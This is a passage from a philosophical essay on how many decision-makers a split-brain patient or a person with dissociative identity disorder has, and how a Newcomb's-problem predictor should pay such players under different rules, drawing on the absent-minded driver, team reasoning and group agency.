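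Brain scans are consistent with the new behavioural results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that a few remaining fibres were enough to keep activity in the two hemispheres coordinated, while Lukas Volz told the 2026 session that a complete cut severely disrupted this coordination. The disruption may not be total. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who still had some networks spanning both hemispheres four decades after surgery, probably linked through deeper parts of the brain.

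No one tested BT in the months after his operation, so it isn't clear whether his brain reorganised itself or never lost its unity. If it did reorganise, the number of deciders in his brain might have changed during his recovery.

### Two minds, one mind or no whole number

Schechter describes the philosophical problem as three plausible claims that can't all be true:

- A split-brain patient has two minds.
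- A split-brain patient is one person.
- Every person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers reject either the first claim or the second, but Schechter rejects the third. In her view, each hemisphere of a typical split-brain patient supports a separate thinker with its own experiences and intentions. Beliefs and desires interact directly within a hemisphere, but between hemispheres they mostly interact through what the patient does and then perceives, as when the left hemisphere gets information about the dollar sign from the finished drawing.

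Schechter nonetheless counts a split-brain patient as one person. The two thinkers can't tell themselves apart, and both use "I" for the same human being, so they can't deal with each other or with anyone else as two people would. She claims that four patients each have two thinkers, and considers this very likely for a fifth. It may be false of another patient, N.G., whose hemispheres have always seemed less independent.

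A common objection is that if a split-brain patient has two minds, so does everyone else, because everyone has two hemispheres. The doctor A. L. Wigan accepted this conclusion in 1844, partly because some people who had lost almost an entire hemisphere managed reasonably well. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, offers a way to avoid that conclusion. According to the theory, an intact brain has one mind because the whole is more integrated than either hemisphere, and cutting the connection results in two minds because each hemisphere is then more integrated than the whole.

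At the 2026 session, the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that results from the new patients support this theory. The theory implies that at some point during the surgery, cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. BT's results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with any theory on which a centimetre of fibres can carry enough information, so they don't show that the change is sudden.

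In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered the possible answers, including one mind, two minds, and two minds only some of the time, and according to Schechter he found them all unacceptable. De Haan and colleagues cite him for the idea that there may be no whole number of conscious agents, and give one and a half as an example. Similarly, if a narrow channel connects two lakes and the water slowly widens it, there will eventually be one lake, but there may be no exact width at which this happens. We could know everything about the water and still have no correct answer to how many lakes there are.

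Nagel's view becomes more plausible the more the differences between patients are a matter of degree. It is easier to accept for decisions than for experience, because half a point of view is hard to imagine. A patient's two hemispheres might decide separately which card each hand should pick up but decide together whether to leave the room. We could then say which decisions they shared without giving a total number of deciders.

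### Streams of consciousness and deciders

The number of streams of consciousness in a brain may differ from the number of deciders. A stream is a set of experiences that someone has together, such as seeing a screen while hearing a voice. We can define a decider as an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, which is something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A brain might have one or several streams and one or several deciders, so there are four possible combinations.

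| | One decider | Two deciders |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | The patient experiences both sides of the screen without combining them, and makes every choice | Only one hemisphere is conscious, but each selects actions for their results |
| Two streams | Each hemisphere has its own experiences, but a shared system selects the response | Each hemisphere has its own experiences and makes its own choices |

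Pinto and colleagues favour one stream of consciousness and one decider, while Schechter favours two of each. De Haan (2021), in *Singularity and consciousness*, allows that a person could have several separate experiences and still have a sense of unity. That sense may arise only when the person has to produce a coherent response. This suggests there could be one decider even if there is more than one stream.

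Ordinary behaviour can't show how many deciders a patient has, because two deciders sharing a body would have to walk in the same direction and would usually have the same reasons for doing so. The most direct test would ask both hemispheres to make a choice at the same time.

De Haan and colleagues propose a version that doesn't depend on the hands. A patient would choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, such as a particular activity, while a scanner recorded each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres' choices were unrelated, this would be a serious problem for the view that the patient has a unified mind.

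To interpret the results, researchers would have to look for agreement beyond what shared preferences explain, and also rule out cross-cueing. Two independent deciders who chose evenly among four options would agree in a quarter of trials. If they shared a favourite, and each chose it 80% of the time and divided the other choices evenly, they would agree in about 65% of trials (0.8² + 3 × 0.0667²) without influencing each other. Different images in the two hemispheres wouldn't be conclusive either, unless they reflected choices, because many unconscious processes run independently in healthy brains too, as de Haan and colleagues note.

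Changing the payoffs would help here too. Suppose a message on the left of the screen offers a reward for picking up a red card, and one on the right offers a reward for a blue card. If each hand repeatedly picked the card named on its own side, and switched cards when the messages changed places, we would have good reason to count two deciders, even if only one hemisphere was conscious.

### Memory and choice in dissociative identity disorder

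Split-brain patients describe an uncooperative hand, not another personality. People with dissociative identity disorder have two or more distinct identities, which may differ in name, manner and stated age, and they report gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting doesn't explain. They haven't had split-brain surgery, and their identities usually take turns being in control.

Psychologists have tested whether memories pass between identities. One identity studies a list of words, and the experimenter then speaks to another identity who claims to know nothing about the list. In a direct test, the second identity tries to pick out the words. Indirect tests measure effects that are harder to notice or fake, such as completing a word fragment more easily after seeing the whole word. Some experiments also include volunteers who pretend to have forgotten the list and people who never saw it.

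The results vary with the task, and the experiments involve single patients or small groups. But the second identity often performs like someone who has seen the words. Information that one identity acquired can affect what another does, even if the patient sincerely experiences a gap in memory. Reported amnesia is therefore weak evidence that the identities decide independently.

Researchers also disagree about the origin of the disorder. In the trauma model, a child who suffers severe and repeated abuse keeps unbearable experiences apart from the rest of life, and separate identities develop around those experiences. Its supporters cite the high rates of childhood abuse patients report. In the sociocognitive model, suggestive therapy, books and films lead distressed people to interpret their changing moods and conflicting wishes as different selves. Its supporters point out that many reports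 of abuse lack independent confirmation and diagnoses rose sharply in the United States after popular accounts of the condition appeared. Both models may be partly right, since trauma could make someone vulnerable while culture shapes the symptoms.

Neither model settles how many deciders there are, because an identity that began with a therapist's suggestion could still have stable aims and act on them, and one that began with trauma might be a state that a single decider enters. People without the disorder also choose differently when they are drunk, frightened or in love, and we usually say that one person has changed their mind. Identities that worked against each other's plans would therefore be better evidence of separate deciders than identities that only chose differently. If one identity hid money from another, and the second claimed not to know where the money was but found it faster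 than chance would explain, the two would have conflicting aims but not separate memories.

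## Whose choice should count when one body holds several deciders?

Anyone running Newcomb's game for a player with two deciders has to settle whose choice determines what goes into the opaque box. Suppose a split-brain player called Iris has one decider in each hemisphere. Her right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, always pulls the opaque box over the line. Each hemisphere then decides whether to grab the transparent box with the hand it controls, and neither can stop the other. They share the winnings, and each wants to maximize the total. No patient has played this game, and researchers dispute whether any patient has two deciders.

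### Three payout rules

The predictor could decide whether to fill the opaque box by forecasting which boxes Iris will take, what her speaking hemisphere (usually the left) will decide, or what share of her deciders will favour taking only one box.

The share rule adapts a proposal from an online forum discussion about brains affected by quantum noise. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so a brain sensitive enough to such events would take one box in some branches and both in others. One participant suggested that the predictor should fill the box in proportion to the weight of the branches in which the player takes one box. A player who decided by tossing a quantum coin would then find $500,000. The share rule extends this idea to divided brains by counting deciders instead of branches,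 so the predictor puts in $500,000 for each hemisphere that it expects to refrain from taking the second box.

If every forecast is correct, Iris receives the following amounts.

| Who grabs the transparent box | Rule: what Iris takes | Rule: what the speaking hemisphere decides | Rule: share of deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hemisphere | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only the right | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
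| Only the left, which speaks | $1,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |
| Both hemispheres | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The organisers can apply the rule about what Iris takes with only a camera, without counting her deciders. Under this rule, though, a hemisphere can refrain and still find the box empty because of what the other one did. The rule about the speaking hemisphere lets the organisers question the decider that counts. But that hemisphere may sincerely claim decisions it never made, and the rule excludes a second decider who may have reasoned just as carefully.

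The share rule gives each hemisphere credit for its own decision, but applying it requires knowing how many deciders there are and how much each one counts. Quantum physics gives each branch a weight, but we have no comparable way to weight hemispheres. Another participant in the forum couldn't see what it meant for part of a brain to one-box, since most of the brain plays no role in the choice and most of the rest would do the same thing whichever choice was made. The reply was that the proposal concerned the weight of branches, but that reply doesn't work in Iris's case. If Nagel was right that a split-brain patient may not have a whole number of minds, and the same is true of deciders, there may be no correct share to pay.

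The forum participants also considered a version in which the predictor puts in the whole million if the share of deciders it expects to refrain is above a cutoff. If the cutoff is half, both of Iris's hemispheres must refrain, so with correct forecasts this version pays the same as the rule based on what she takes.

### What each hemisphere should do

Suppose each hemisphere follows EDT, and their choices are independent. Let s be the chance that the other hemisphere grabs. If the predictor forecasts what Iris takes, and is right with probability r, a hemisphere can expect:

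- Refrain: (1 − s)rM + s[(1 − r)M + K]
- Grab: (1 − r)M + K

Refraining is therefore better by

(1 − s)[(2r − 1)M − K].

With r = 0.99 and s = 0.3, the advantage is $685,300. It shrinks as s rises, because a single grab is enough to make Iris a two-boxer.

If the predictor forecasts only the left hemisphere's decision, the right hemisphere's choice is no evidence about whether the million is there. The right hemisphere then gains (1 − s)K, or $700, by grabbing the transparent box, since the left hemisphere might not have taken it. Like the wind earlier, the right hemisphere can change who gets the $1,000 but not what the predictor expected. The left hemisphere is still better off refraining, by (2r − 1)M − (1 − s)K.

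Under the share rule, each hemisphere's decision is evidence about its own half of the million. If the predictor is right about each decision with probability r, refraining is better by (2r − 1)M/2 − (1 − s)K. The table compares the rules at r = 0.99 and s = 0.3.

| What the predictor forecasts | Left hemisphere's gain from refraining | Right hemisphere's gain from refraining |
|---|---|---|
| What Iris takes | $685,300 | $685,300 |
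| The left hemisphere's decision | $979,300 | −$700 |
| Each hemisphere's decision, for half the million | $489,300 | $489,300 |

The hemispheres' choices may not be independent, however. They shared a brain for years before the surgery and may have learned the same arguments about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts only the left hemisphere's decision, and let c be the chance that the left hemisphere makes the same choice as the right, whichever choice that is. The right hemisphere can then expect:

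- Refrain: crM + (1 − c)[(1 − r)M + K]
- Grab: c[(1 − r)M + K] + (1 − c)(rM + K)

Refraining is better when

(2c − 1)(2r − 1)M > cK.

At r = 0.99, any c above about 0.5003 is enough to make refraining the better choice. If c is 0.6, the right hemisphere gains $195,400 on average by refraining, although the predictor never forecast the right hemisphere's choice.

Frequent agreement wouldn't show that c is high, because hemispheres with the same preferences would often agree even if their choices were independent. The right hemisphere's choice is evidence only if, in the games where it grabs, the left hemisphere would probably have grabbed too.

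CDT recommends grabbing whatever c is, because neither hemisphere can change what is already in the box. FDT's advice depends on whether the hemispheres run the same procedure. If they do, the right hemisphere's reasoning also determines what the left one does, so FDT recommends that the right hemisphere refrain.

If Schechter is right that the two thinkers in a split-brain patient can't tell themselves apart, a decider might not know whether the predictor forecast its decision or the other thinker's. If it thinks the two are equally likely, and the choices are independent, its expected gain from refraining is half of $979,300 minus half of $700, or $489,300, the same as under the share rule. The decider is in much the same position as Neal's player, who can't tell whether they are real or simulated.

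### The absent-minded driver

Should one hemisphere treat the other's choice as fixed, or assume that the other will make the same choice? Economists have argued over a similar question about a single forgetful person. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

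At the bar, he can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he won't know which is which. If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so turning off would be worth 2 on average. He wants to abandon his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit.

Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

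p² + 4p(1 − p),

which is largest, at 4/3, when he turns off with probability 1/3. On that plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at an exit he should be 60% confident that he is at the first. If he now chooses again for the rest of the journey, and keeps that belief, he prefers to turn off with probability 2/3. A new plan would change the belief too, and the only plan he would never want to revise is to turn off with probability 5/9. From the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

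The conflict disappears if the driver controls only what he does at this exit, and assumes that his "twin-self" at the other exit will keep to the plan:

- Turning off is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

Because the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the original plan of turning off with probability 1/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, hold that this analysis is correct and that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver can't decide at one exit what he will do at another, and he can coordinate his actions only before he sets out. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, goes further and argues that in a properly stated problem, no one faces the same decision twice on one journey. He treats the driver as two agents, either of whom might reach an exit first.

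In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answer their critics. They doubt that anyone would think of the drive as a game between two selves who each take the other's choice as given. Gilboa's game also has a solution in which one agent turns off and the other continues, which is worth 2 on average, more than the real driver can achieve by any plan. Aumann and his colleagues had mocked the idea of controlling a future exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious for one rational person to behave like several independent agents. They find some appeal in both ways of reasoning but think neither is always right.

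Writers also disagree about the driver's beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, compares him to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier waking. "Thirders" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" say one half. Schwarz argues that only thirders face a paradox about the driver, but Piccione and Rubinstein had considered beliefs like a halfer's and thought the example was still paradoxical.

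Gilboa's description fits Iris better than it fits the driver. Iris's two deciders exist at the same time, and each controls one hand. If each knows which hemisphere it is, one can grab while the other refrains, whereas the driver must follow the same plan at both exits. In *Absentminded driver*, Yudkowsky attributes the correlation between the driver's two decisions to imperfect memory. The same mind meets what looks like the same exit twice, so it reasons the same way. Iris's hemispheres have less in common, and we would have to measure how closely their choices match.

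An example from Piccione and Rubinstein suggests how the hemispheres might coordinate even if they can share very little information. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to signal whether to fire. Similarly, one hemisphere might be unable to convey its reasons to the other but could still tap a finger to mean "leave the box alone".

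### Reasoning as a team

Each hemisphere could ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" This is the central idea of team reasoning, a theory that the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately. A team reasoner works out which combination of acts would be best for the team and then does her part in it.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, explain the theory with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. High is obviously the better choice, and in one experiment 54 out of 56 students chose it. Yet standard game theory implies only that a player should choose whichever option she expects the other to choose. A team reasoner sees that the best combination is for both to choose high, so she chooses high.

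Iris would face a game of this kind if each box were so heavy that she needed both hands to move it. If her hands reached for different boxes, she would get nothing. In the original game, a hemisphere that follows EDT doesn't need to think as part of a team if the predictor forecasts what Iris takes, because refraining is then no worse for it, whatever the other hemisphere does.

Team reasoning makes more difference when the predictor forecasts only the left hemisphere's decision. If c is 0.9, under EDT the right hemisphere should refrain, because grabbing would be evidence that the left was grabbing too. But the pair does best if the left refrains and the right grabs, which is worth $991,000, compared with $990,000 if both refrain. A team could choose that combination if each hemisphere knew which one it was. Otherwise it couldn't assign them different acts, just as the driver can't assign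 different acts to his two selves.

This doesn't settle whether one-boxing is rational, since a team can follow causal decision theory (CDT) too. Such a team would want at least one hand to take the transparent box, whatever the predictor had forecast.

It is also unclear when someone should reason as a member of a team. Gold's *Team Reasoning* contrasts Bacharach's view with Sugden's. Bacharach thinks that features of a situation can trigger a psychological process of identifying with a group, and that someone who identifies with the group will aim to do her part even if some members don't. Sugden thinks she needs some assurance that the others also think of themselves as members. Iris's hemispheres might meet Bacharach's condition simply because each calls the same human being "I". Sugden's would be harder to meet, because neither hemisphere can ask the other what it intends. Gold adds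 that experiments comparing team reasoning with rival explanations of coordination have had mixed results.

The philosopher A. S. Roth argues that if team reasoning is distinct from individual reasoning, a team reasoner must be entitled to expect, without evidence, that the others will join in. A hemisphere that follows EDT doesn't need this entitlement, because when c is high, its own choice is its evidence about what the other hemisphere will do.

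### When two deciders make one agent

If the hemispheres did work as a team, the predictor might be able to forecast the team's decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in a book that some groups, such as companies and governments, really are agents. List explains in *Group agency and social ontology* that, on their view, social scientists often have good reason to attribute beliefs and aims to a group, although its agency ultimately rests on its individual members.

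According to Gold and Sugden, Pettit and the philosopher Carol Rovane both hold that an agent must be able to form judgements and take steps to keep them consistent. By this demanding standard, two strangers who push a car together aren't a group agent, although Gold and Sugden think they may be reasoning as a team. Iris's hemispheres could likewise cooperate over the boxes without sharing a view of anything else.

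Counting votes isn't always enough to keep a group's judgements consistent. Suppose a player had three deciders with the following opinions.

| Decider | Is the predictor accurate? | Would an accurate predictor make one-boxing the better choice? | Should we take one box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for taking one box has majority support, but the majority votes to take two. List and Pettit propose constraints on how groups combine their members' opinions to prevent failures like this. A predictor would have to know whether these deciders vote on the reasons or on the boxes, because the two methods lead to different decisions. The share rule would put a third of a million in the box either way.

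Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could come to exist. On Pettit's account, a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it seems only an existing agent could undertake that.

Iris may avoid this puzzle, because her brain was undivided before her surgery. She could have resolved then that neither hand would touch the transparent box, much as the driver makes his plan at the bar. If both hemispheres remembered the resolution and kept to it, the predictor could forecast a single policy by examining her before the operation. But to be one group agent, the hemispheres would also need some way to revise the resolution together. If the organisers announced that the million would now go to two-boxers, and one hand grabbed the transparent box while the other pushed it back, Iris would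 have two deciders who share an old agreement.

### Identities that take turns

When a player has dissociative identity disorder, usually only one identity is in control when the player chooses, but the predictor may have examined a different one. Suppose one identity, Anna, would take one box, and another, Bea, would take both. If the predictor examines Anna and assumes that she will play, but Bea is in control, Bea takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor instead examines Bea and assumes that she will play, but Anna is in control, Anna takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

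In both games, the predictor may have been right about the identity it examined. To forecast the actual decision, it also has to forecast which identity will make it. Examining both identities would help only if the predictor also knew what makes the player switch between them. That could require information about the room, the time of day or the other people present, even if the predictor isn't forecasting where the boxes end up.

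The identity at the table may not know whether the predictor examined her. If the other identity's decision is unrelated to hers, she is in the same position as Ruth after her possible stroke. At r = 0.99, EDT recommends one-boxing if she thinks the chance that the predictor examined her is more than about one in a thousand. An identity who is certain that the predictor examined the other one should take both boxes, unless her choice is evidence about what the other would have decided. Her report of amnesia wouldn't be enough to show that she has no information about the examination.

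The share rule suits alternating identities better than it suits hemispheres. Like the forum's quantum player, someone with two identities might act in either of two ways but will act in only one. If Anna will be in control with probability 0.7, a predictor who knew this would put $700,000 in the box. Anna would then leave with $700,000, or Bea with $701,000.

However, the identities may not see the winnings as shared. Anna might give up the $1,000 for the sake of a million that Bea will spend. Gold explains that some theories of team reasoning let a team sacrifice one member's interests for a larger total, while Sugden's allows only cooperation that benefits everyone. On Sugden's view, Anna would have no reason to act as part of the team unless she could expect to benefit from the money too.

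### Conflicting motives in an undivided mind

Ordinary people also have conflicting motives. A player may resolve to take one box and then feel tempted by the $1,000 she can see in the other. If Iris's hemispheres count as separate deciders, it may seem arbitrary not to count this player's caution and greed separately too.

Decision theorists sometimes model one person as several agents. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold treats self-control as a problem of cooperation between a series of short-lived agents, each of whom chooses at a particular time. One agent enjoys an evening out, and a later one fails an exam. Earlier agents can try to influence later ones, but the standard theory has no place for willpower. Gold proposes that the agents think of themselves as a team over time, which gives each a reason to carry out its part of an earlier plan. *Guard against temptation*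 applies the same idea to people whose judgement shifts when the time comes to act, as a player's might when she sees the boxes.

The success of such a model isn't evidence that a person contains several deciders. Gold notes that treating someone as a series of agents doesn't commit us to any view about what people are made of. Only the present agent can act when the player reaches for the boxes, so the agents in the series never compete for them at the same moment. The present agent also usually remembers what the earlier ones planned.

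The comparison with caution and greed fails for a different reason. Neither motive can move a hand by itself. They influence a single decision that moves both hands, so a predictor can forecast the result of the conflict without deciding which motive is the player. Iris's conflict, by contrast, may continue until her hands meet on the table. If we showed each of her hemispheres a different set of payoffs, each might also respond to its own set, whereas an undivided player who saw both sets would weigh them together.

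Someone could press the objection by dividing the ordinary mind into a deliberative system and an emotional one. If the emotional system could seize the transparent box while the deliberative system was still choosing to leave it, and would stop if the payoffs changed, there would be a good case for counting it as a second decider. But people usually give in to temptation by wavering, changing their minds and then reaching for the box deliberately. If an undivided player wavers all afternoon and finally takes only the opaque box, then what she takes, what she says she decided and what all her deciders favour are the same. A predictor who foresaw this would pay her $1,000,000 under any of the three rules.
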